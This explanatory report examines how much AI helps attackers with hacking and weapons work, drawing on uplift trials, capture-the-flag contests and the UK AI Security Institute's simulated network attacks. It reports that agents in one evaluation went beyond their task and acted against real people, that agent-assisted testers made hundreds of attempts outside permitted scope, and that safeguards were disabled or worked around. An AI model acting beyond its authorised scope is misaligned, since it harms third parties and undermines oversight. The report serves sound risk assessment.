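# How much AI helps attackers with hacking and weapons development, and whether the same abilities can serve defence

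## What uplift means and how it is measured

Uplift is the gain in success, speed or quality that a person gets from using AI, compared with doing the same task without it. It has become the usual measure in the debate over whether general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, make it easier to break into computer systems or to develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. AI developers and governments use uplift studies when deciding how freely a model should circulate and what safeguards it needs. The same models also speed up medical research and help defenders find software flaws to repair, so the debate also covers whether defenders gain as much as attackers do.

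Organisations use "uplift" more loosely than that definition suggests. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND, a research institute, counts any increase in human performance, while the UK government's AI Security Institute looks at harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used the word for changes between one model version and the next, rather than changes in what people can do. The word may also mislead because it implies improvement, and *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that some uplift studies find none.

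### The comparison group

To measure uplift, researchers need a control group of people who attempt the task without AI, and they must decide what else that group may use. Suppose 1% of beginners complete a task with no help, 5% with an ordinary internet connection, and 15% with the internet and an AI model. Compared with no help, the internet and AI together multiply the success rate by fifteen. Compared with the internet alone, adding AI multiplies it by three. Real attackers already have the internet, so the smaller figure is a better guide to what AI has changed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes uplift studies as comparisons with a relevant baseline, such as internet access.

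The same reasoning applies to marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what the internet, books and existing tools already allow. Marginal risk is a broader idea than uplift because it concerns harm to society, not only performance on a task. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it: identifying the threat and the attacker, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence of added risk, assessing how easily new defences could meet it, and stating the remaining assumptions. A large uplift can therefore mean little marginal risk if spam filters or police work would stop the result anyway. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined left the analysis incomplete. Their risk estimates date from early 2024, but the complaint still applies.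 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

"Existing tools" now include earlier AI models, so each new release can look harmless even as the overall success rate climbs. If a free model already gets 12% of beginners through the invented task, a new one that gets 15% through adds only three percentage points. Five releases that each raise the success rate by a quarter will triple it. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

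It is also hard to keep AI out of the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), notes that search engines now build in AI and that participants may consult a chatbot after hours. Such leakage shrinks the measured effect. If a quarter of the internet-only group secretly used AI as well as the AI group did, its success rate would rise from 5% to 7.5%, and the measured uplift would fall from threefold to twofold. Some testers restrict the control group to the sort of online resources that existed in 2023. This gives a cleaner comparison, but the baseline no longer matches what attackers can use today.

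### From 5% to 15%

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the invented case, with internet access as the baseline, it is 15 ÷ 5 = 3. The absolute difference is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. A reader needs both numbers because a higher ratio doesn't always mean more additional successes. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% also has a risk ratio of 3 but adds only two successes per thousand attempts, while a rise from 50% to 60% has a ratio of 1.2 and adds a hundred.

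Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), prefer the ratio because it allows comparison across tasks. When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has made a new ability possible. In a small trial, however, the control group may have no successes by chance. If the true success rate without AI is 5%, this will happen in about one in eight control groups of 40 people.

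Small trials can miss real effects too. Suppose AI triples the true success rate from 5% to 15%, and a trial with 40 people in each group matches those rates exactly, with two successes without AI and six with it. Fisher's exact test, a common statistical test, gives a P value of about 0.26. That is the probability of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference and all the test's other assumptions held. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" only when P is 0.05 or lower, so they would report that this trial found no significant uplift.

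A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. Here the 95% interval runs from a risk ratio of about 0.6 to one of about 14, so the result is compatible with AI lowering the success rate and also with AI multiplying it about fourteenfold. The "95%" describes the method. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers repeatedly calculated such intervals in valid studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. It does not follow that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

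"Not significant" therefore does not mean "no effect". Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimated that between 76% and 85% of those discussing a nonsignificant finding made this mistake. In medicine, the mistake can hide probable benefits. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* reanalysed 113 nonsignificant outcomes from "negative" drug and treatment trials, and for 23 of them the probability that the treatment beat the control was above 90%. To support a claim that AI gives no worrying uplift, researchers would have to fix in advance how much uplift counts as worrying and then show that all plausible effects are below that level, which an interval reaching 14 does not do.

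A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 40 people per group, a standard test would detect the rise from 5% to 15% only about one time in three. The researchers would need roughly 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and roughly 230 for a 95% chance. Few trials have been that large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies with eight and ten participants.

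Methodologists disagree about which error to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and they recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. *Principles and Guidelines* instead proposes a stricter significance cut-off of 0.005 for new claims about AI, arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. In the invented case, the stricter cut-off would raise the group size needed for an 80% chance of detection from 140 to nearly 240. A trial just large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift would miss a threefold uplift almost half the time.

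### Four kinds of evidence

Besides trials with people, the evidence includes question-and-answer benchmarks, which are the easiest to gather results from. These are fixed sets of exam-style questions on, for example, why a laboratory procedure went wrong, and anyone with access can rerun them on each new model. For some years the results were reassuring, because a model that knew less than the experts probably could not take a beginner very far. They no longer are, since AI now outperforms experts on most biology benchmarks, according to a post from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. But a high score doesn't show whether a person could turn good answers into finished work. Scores can also misrepresent the model's own ability. Bengio and colleagues note that a model may have seen the test questions during training, which inflates its score, while poor prompting can hide what it is able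 to do.

Randomised trials with people measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to an AI group or a control group, so that apart from luck the groups differ only in their access to AI. For legal and ethical reasons, researchers cannot have anyone build a weapon or attack a hospital, so they give volunteers harmless stand-in tasks. A volunteer may give up where a determined attacker would go on for months. Each trial also covers only one or a few of the possible routes to harm, and finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Tasks done on paper or at a computer are easier to arrange than laboratory work, but many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues consulted doubted that such tasks resemble a real weapons project.

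Other researchers test AI agents working alone. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, for example inside a simulated computer network. If an agent can do the whole job, anyone able to start it can get the job done, whatever their own skill. This inference is only reliable to the extent that the simulation matches real conditions. Bengio and colleagues warn that results from tests in which the model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. In biology, an agent at a computer can plan an experiment, but a person or a machine still has to handle the material.

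Agent tests can also reveal a gap in trials with people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone, and both together. Suppose an agent working alone completed the invented task 20% of the time, compared with 15% for people using AI. Human involvement would be lowering the success rate, and a trial that compared only people with and without AI would understate what an attacker could achieve by delegating the task to the agent.

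Reports of real misuse come from developers who catch it on their own services and from security companies that investigate attacks. These reports are the only evidence that somebody has used AI to do harm. But they have no control group, so nobody can tell whether the attacker would have managed without AI, and a rise in reported attacks may reflect better detection. Developers also cannot see how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially for biological attacks, which are so rare that several years without one would be expected anyway.

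### Whose uplift, and with which model

Average uplift can hide large differences between users. Beginners have the most to learn, but they may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. A researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of practice. Trained people can check and apply the answers they get. Experts may need no help with routine steps, so a simple task leaves them almost no room to improve. On a hard research problem, though, saving them even a modest amount of time could matter a great deal.

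Whether beginners or experts deserve more attention depends on the threat. Many beginners who each have a small chance of success could produce as many successful attacks as a few experts who each have a much better chance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk, which would at least require researchers to specify which attackers they are worried about. Most evidence so far concerns less skilled people, partly because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to score.

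Results also go out of date. Four new frontier models (those among the most capable of their day) appeared while the biology trial described in the METR post was under way. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND trial, tested people between September 2025 and January 2026 and was published in late May, when all the models it had used were from the previous year. A model can also change during a trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a model begin to refuse more requests after an update, although its name stayed the same. Users also get better at using AI, so repeating a trial with the same model might give a different result.

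METR's post proposes large trials perhaps twice a year, with benchmarks in between. Vaccaro and colleagues would also fit a statistical formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. There are so few trials to fit it to that the formula would be unreliable for now, especially for a model much stronger than any in those trials.

### The life of a software flaw

In computer security, the harm from an attack also depends on how fast defenders respond. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security, and it may go unnoticed for years. A criminal or spy agency that finds one may keep it secret and write an exploit, a working way of using it. A security researcher will usually report it privately to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward. This is called disclosure. The finder commonly agrees not to discuss the flaw publicly for a set time while the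 maker confirms it, writes a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw) and checks that the patch breaks nothing else.

The maker then releases the patch and usually publishes a notice about the flaw. The patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to work out what was wrong. A phone may update itself overnight, but a hospital or power company may first have to test the patch and schedule a shutdown, and some old equipment never gets a patch. A user's exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a vulnerability and the user has not yet installed the patch. It can open before the maker knows of the flaw, if an attacker finds it first. Finding flaws faster shortens the window only if repair and installation keep up.

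### Dual use and the offence-defence balance

Knowledge or tools are dual use if they can serve both protective and harmful ends. A program that finds software flaws can help a company fix them or a thief break in, and knowledge of how a virus spreads can help people design a vaccine or cause an outbreak. A request to an AI model may look the same in both cases. Kapoor and colleagues observe that using a model to look for vulnerabilities is not necessarily misuse. A developer who wants to block attackers must therefore separate them from legitimate users, because blocking everyone would also take the tool away from some defenders.

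The offence-defence balance compares the money, time and skilled labour attackers need to succeed with what defenders need to stop them. If AI halves what attackers need and cuts what defenders need by three quarters, attacks become easier but the balance still moves towards defence. An attacker may need only one of the many unrepaired flaws a defender has to worry about, but defenders have better access to their own systems and can examine them first. Bengio and colleagues add that organisations in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools without standard ways of assuring their quality, a constraint attackers do not share. The balance can also differ between fields, since a software maker can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly.

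## The RAND trial of AI help for less skilled hackers, and its repeat with AI agents

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test whether AI makes less skilled people better at attacking computer systems. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial with 157 participants, some of them novices and others technical people, including some with a background in cybersecurity. Half, chosen at random, could consult AI models, and the other half worked without AI. The AI group used leading models of 2025 as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants in this group could ask for advice or code, but still had to carry out the attack themselves.

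The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, a common format in security training. Players break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, to prove they got in. RAND arranged its challenges into three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up a whole attack. Together, the chains covered network operations, operating system weaknesses, and finding and using software vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours.

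AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains.

An 18-point gain would matter if it were real. But dividing 157 people by both AI access and skill leaves only about 40 in each group, assuming equal numbers of novices and technical participants. Suppose 8 of 40 novices finished without AI and 15 of 40 finished with it, a gap of about 18 points. Fisher's exact test gives a P value of about 0.14, so chance could fairly easily produce such a gap. The trial therefore does not rule out that chatbots helped novices considerably with simple attacks.

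Eight hours with a 2025 chatbot was not enough to get non-experts through the harder chains. It is less clear whether AI brought anyone closer, because a count of completed chains doesn't distinguish people who failed at the last task from people who failed at the first.

Results on the separate questions within each chain fill part of that gap. Novices gained most on the first questions, a pattern Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. Even the motivation could matter outside a trial, because a beginner who would once have given up might keep trying. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

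Safeguards also held the AI group back. Models refused at least one request from half its members, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much commercial chatbots help when their safeguards are in place. Someone using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would avoid that delay, but the model would usually be less capable.

### Comparing only the people who finished

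Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant. Comparing only finishers can also mislead, even in a large randomised trial, because AI may change who finishes, so the finishers in the two groups may differ in skill.

Suppose 100 people work without AI and only the 10 most skilled finish, taking four hours each. Another 100 people work with AI. The 10 most skilled finish in two hours each, and 20 less skilled people who would have failed without it finish in seven. AI helped all 30 finishers, but their average time is 5 hours 20 minutes, compared with four hours in the first group, which makes it look as if AI slowed people down.

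The bias can also run the other way. If refusals lead the slower members of the AI group to give up, only the quicker members' times are counted, and AI seems to save more time than it does. Keeping everyone in the comparison is safer, for example by comparing the share of each full group that has finished by each hour, up to the time limit.

### Beginners and experts in reverse engineering

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gains among novices may reflect "skill levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled most. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to understand malicious software. The researchers, from Arizona State University, the University of Padua and the French research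 school Eurecom, gave two specially written programs to 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each person had AI help with one program, chosen at random, and worked on the other without it.

Under this design, the same people work both with and without AI, so neither condition can end up with stronger participants. The order of the conditions can still affect the results. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a Meta study of 62 employees, everyone worked for an hour without AI and then for an hour with it, so anything they learned in the first hour could be mistaken for uplift from AI in the second. Basque and colleagues avoided this by randomising both the order of the programs and which one came with AI.

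Two researchers scored each participant's written explanations out of eight, and the team divided the scores by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an improvement of about 98% based on the unrounded figures. Experts showed no significant change.

The paper describes the novices as reaching expert level with AI because their points per minute no longer differed significantly from the experts'. With 24 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups were equal. Measuring points per minute can also reward stopping early. A person who earns two points in 20 minutes has a better rate than one who earns six points in 80 minutes, but understands much less of the program.

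AI saved the experts time on standard algorithms, which it recognised well, but they spent longer on some of the custom code. Asking it to find vulnerabilities tended to go badly. Three participants reported a flaw that the AI had invented, and they spent more than three times the average time on the parts of the program where the flaw was supposed to be. People who used this feature more also tended to score lower, although those who were already struggling may have turned to it more often.

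Such false leads were rarer than a summary on EURECOM's website suggests. EURECOM attributes false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions to AI suggestions. In the paper, 20 of the 96 write-ups contained a misunderstanding, and 10 of those came from people working without AI.

The experiment is weak evidence about complete beginners, because its novices had two years of reverse-engineering experience on average. Some of them might have counted as technical participants in RAND's trial. The experiment also used older models than RAND did, with GPT-4o as the default.

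### The same challenges, given to agents

Four weeks after publishing its trial, RAND published a second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the AI usage cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and they stepped in only to get around hung processes.

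In the first study, a person carried out the attack with advice from a chatbot. In the second, the agent ran the commands, read the results and chose the next step. This removes much of the work that beginners get stuck on. A novice using a chatbot has to recognise that a command has failed and describe the failure well enough to get a useful answer, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else.

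RAND changed both the model and how it was used, so the retest cannot separate their effects. A contest held during the months of the original trial suggests that the switch to agents mattered a good deal. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent system that used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to capture 38 of 45 flags in NeuroGrid, a capture-the-flag contest held in November 2025 by the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box. 0ca, the entrant, solved nothing by hand, and only started the agents, watched for them to stop, and encouraged them to try new approaches when they gave up. The challenges were different from RAND's, and a contestant with a purpose-built agent system is not a novice. Still, agents could already solve difficult security challenges on their own when RAND's participants were asking chatbots for advice.

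In the retest, one model used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved time and money. Some of the recorded times and costs may therefore be lower than those of a fresh attempt. Sperisen and colleagues treat the incident as a warning to organisations that only partly clean up after a break-in.

### Whether novices could do the same

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no cybersecurity expertise can now solve all these challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. They also think it is reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

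The conclusion about the challenges is well supported, but no novices took part in the retest. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could tell a hung process from a slow one. A beginner might stop the agent too soon or believe a false report of success. Having to install the agent may also put some people off, though RAND points out that a chatbot can help with the installation.

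The retest had no control group either. This matters less for the harder challenges, because the original trial gives a rough baseline. Almost nobody in it completed those chains without AI, or even with a chatbot. Even if only a third of novices could get an agent to work, the uplift would be large. More people completed the easiest chain without AI, so the size of any gain there is harder to guess.

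The wider claim about unpatched systems needs more evidence. A capture-the-flag system always contains a usable flaw, and in these tests nobody was watching for intruders. A criminal has to find a suitable target and avoid detection long enough to turn access into money or damage. An attacker using a commercial AI service may also run into refusals or lose the account. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and they note that tests of attack alone leave out whatever help AI gives defenders.

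How much this weakens their claim depends on the target. A company that monitors its network might notice an agent trying one approach after another. The test was much closer to the conditions at a small organisation with an old, unpatched server and nobody checking the logs. RAND's assumption is plausible for targets like that, but the retest gives little reason to extend it to well-defended ones.

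### People with agents and people without

Hack The Box used its contest results to compare people using agents with people working without AI, which neither RAND study did. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published in March 2026, reports that 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. Of these, 87 AI teams (about 73%) and 441 human-only teams (46%) solved at least one. Among the teams that did, the AI teams had an average solve rate of 27%, about 1.7 times the human-only teams' 16%.

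The report gives more prominence to a figure of 3.2 for all active teams, which the company got by calculating the ratio of solve rates for each challenge and averaging the ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that very few people solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human teams 20%, while on a harder one the rates are 5% and 1%. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, but the AI teams have solved only 2.1 times as many challenges per team.

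A larger problem is that the teams chose whether to use AI. People who prepare an agent for a contest may be more skilled or more committed than casual entrants, and would then do better even without it. The two sides also entered separate events, and 0ca reports that the AI event offered $50,000 in AI credits to its top three teams. Some human-only "teams" were people playing alone, such as diemoeve, who finished in the top four (*Neurogrid CTF*). Because nobody assigned the teams at random, the ratios do not measure how much AI improved performance, although Hack The Box calls its study the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind. The AI teams also differed in how they divided the work between people and agents. Hack The Box says these teams had human oversight, but 0ca left all the solving to the agents.

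Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its report recommends that employers train their staff to direct AI agents, and the company sells such training. The AI teams' advantage did shrink to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams, and the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, against 32 for the best AI team. But a training company also benefits from evidence that skilled people still matter. In its summary of the report, Hack The Box adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than their human counterparts, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Among the top 5%, AI teams were about four times faster. These times cover only the teams that solved a given challenge, so they have the same weakness as RAND's figures for finishers.

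*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) avoided the problem of self-selection in a trial of penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers sorted 40 people into 20 pairs with similar experience and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair Claude Code. The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused authorised work. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated network.

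All 40 participants broke into the outer, internet-facing part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent then reached the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without AI, a risk ratio of 4.3 and a difference of 50 percentage points. Treating the two groups as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 1.5 to 13, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI also found more weaknesses and earned a higher score for their severity, though the highest individual score went to someone without AI.

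The trial with AI agents gives much stronger evidence of uplift than the chatbot trial did, though for a different group of people. Its participants could all break into the outer part of a network in eight hours, so they were not beginners. The trial therefore supports the view that agents make people with some skill more dangerous, but it does not test RAND's conclusion about novices.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone for the same length of time. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average of 15.3 for people using it, but never reached the internal network. It kept working on one application that led no further. At least one participant saw the agent stall on the same application and redirected it to another, which led to the internal network. Human judgement about where to spend time seems to have helped, although a single run with one model is weak evidence. RAND's agents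 needed no such direction, perhaps because a capture-the-flag challenge has a fixed goal, while a penetration tester must decide what is worth pursuing.

Practising penetration testers seem to divide the work with AI in much the same way. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all of them in mainland China, and 159 had used AI for such testing in the past year. More than half of those users relied mainly on general coding agents, and only 9% on chatbots. But 87% said a person still had to intervene at some point.

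People using the agent were also more likely to test systems outside the area they had permission to attack. Fifteen of the 20 did so, compared with 2 of the 20 people without AI. The agent group made 505 such attempts and the other group made 8, with four people making most of these attempts. A criminal would not be bound by such limits, but each extra attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. The trial did not measure detection, so it cannot show how many of the 13 people who got inside would have gone unnoticed.

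## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a simulated company network that, unlike capture-the-flag challenges such as RAND's, had no deliberately planted flaw. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, working without human help, took control of the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

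### What a range adds to a puzzle

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI agents can attempt attacks safely. AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges and later built its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that those challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring a real attacker faces. A range can combine several operating systems, a realistic network layout and defensive tools. An agent has to work out which machines matter and carry what it learns from one to the next.

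Small failure rates also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 94% of the time and can't retry would complete a 32-step task only about 14% of the time, compared with about 72% at 99% per step. Real agents can retry, which makes the effect smaller, but it still helps explain why models with similar scores on short tasks can differ greatly on a range. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 94% on individual network-attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest range.

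AISI gives a model several attempts at a simulated network, called a range, and counts how many reach the final goal. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, so testers can also see how far a failed attempt got. Ranges without an attack route built in by the designers have no list of steps, so the main result is whether the model reached the goal.

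AISI also reports the time taken, the estimated price and the number of tokens used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, results kept improving up to the largest budget AISI tried, 100 million tokens, so a failed attempt might have succeeded with a larger budget. The cost of a successful attack also depends on the success rate. If each attempt costs $100 and three in ten succeed, an attacker pays about $333 per success, compared with $100 if every attempt succeeds.

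### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first offered to selected defenders, became the first model to complete The Last Ones. A newer version completed it more often in May, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

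| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
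| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar results. Fisher's exact test gives a P value of about 0.37 for the rise from three completions to six, so chance could easily explain it. Gentic.news earlier reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, one fewer than in May. The same report gave GPT-5.5 a slightly higher score than Mythos Preview on expert capture-the-flag tasks, at 71.4% against 68.6%. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on Zero Energy is much too large to attribute to chance.

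In August AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their assigned task and acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with staff monitoring runs in real time and tighter limits on internet access.

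Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can find its own way through a network whose security design had passed a review. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, helped with the review. The network's protections included a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that watches machines for malicious activity. AISI told the agents to gain administrator control of the research part of the network, without further guidance.

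Zorz gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, with 73.1 million tokens used. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. The "five hours" in Constantin's (2026) headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of the median time.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* notes that the twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of infrastructure problems, so it counts as neither a success nor a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 74% and 100% (95% confidence interval). That range applies only to repeated attempts on Zero Energy. Another network might have no route that the models could find, and more runs on Zero Energy would not show whether that was the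 case.

Both Astra models did original security research during the test. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. This is a bigger change than a higher completion rate, because a model limited to familiar attacks is of little use against a network without familiar flaws.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP report, describes the institute as surprised by the speed of progress. Because two models now succeed every time, the range can distinguish stronger models only by speed and cost. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models, but it expects to test them.

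### How the test conditions change the estimate of danger

The Zero Energy result applies most directly to an attacker who has a model without safeguards and some access to an unmonitored network. Few attackers are in that position today, though more could be within a year.

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards because, as it explained in August, it wants to find out the most that a model can do. The result therefore overstates the danger from someone with an ordinary OpenAI account. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many get through. An attacker can keep trying, but a 15-hour attack involves a great many requests, and each one gives OpenAI another chance to block the work or close the account. None of this protection would apply to a stolen model or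 an equally capable open-weight one.

The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to investigate alerts or disconnect a compromised computer. This too makes the result look more dangerous than an attack on a well-monitored company would be. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks about avoiding detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was not noticeably stealthier despite its large gains elsewhere. But detection only helps if someone acts on it, and a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run that began at 6pm on a Friday would finish before 9:30am on Saturday, when many smaller organisations have nobody at work.

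An error in the network's configuration also helped the models by letting them reach internal services that AISI had meant to keep behind an outer layer of machines. They still had no passwords or accounts. The result is therefore weak evidence about breaking into such a company from the internet, but stronger evidence about what could happen once an intruder has some access. Real intruders can get that access in other ways, such as by tricking an employee.

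Two further choices made the network easier to attack than a fully up-to-date one. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards. A careful company would have both the protections and the patches, but many companies would not, so the test may be closer to their normal conditions than its "hardened" label suggests.

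The effect of the network's size and tidiness is harder to judge. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, so an attacker has less to search. But it has no real users to deceive and no forgotten old equipment, which give attackers openings in real companies. It also gives little information about attacks on cloud services, because it has none, although most organisations now depend on them.

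Some of the test conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale when a participant redirected a stalled agent towards the part of the network that mattered. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy provides no uplift figure. It does suggest that uplift could be very large for someone with an unrestricted copy of the model who otherwise could not attack such a network at all.

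### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the highest cyber rating and High is the one below. A model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also counts if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August 2026 it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it gave the model that rating on release in September.

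AISI believes its result supports the rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy fits the part of the definition about new attacks fairly well, since the agents received only a goal and had to do their own research. The result is much weaker evidence about "many" real critical systems, because it comes from one simulated network.

Irregular judged that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. The two evaluations may not conflict, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Zero Energy had strong controls but no defenders, and a stricter tester might not call that hardened. OpenAI could have used the same ambiguity to keep Astra at High, but chose the more cautious reading.

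The rating does not forbid release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. That version also called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI says its measures for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring everything the model does in a task, along with its written reasoning, and a check for misaligned behaviour that could block internal use. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as high-risk. OpenAI decides whether such measures are sufficient, so the strength of the commitment depends heavily on the company's judgement.

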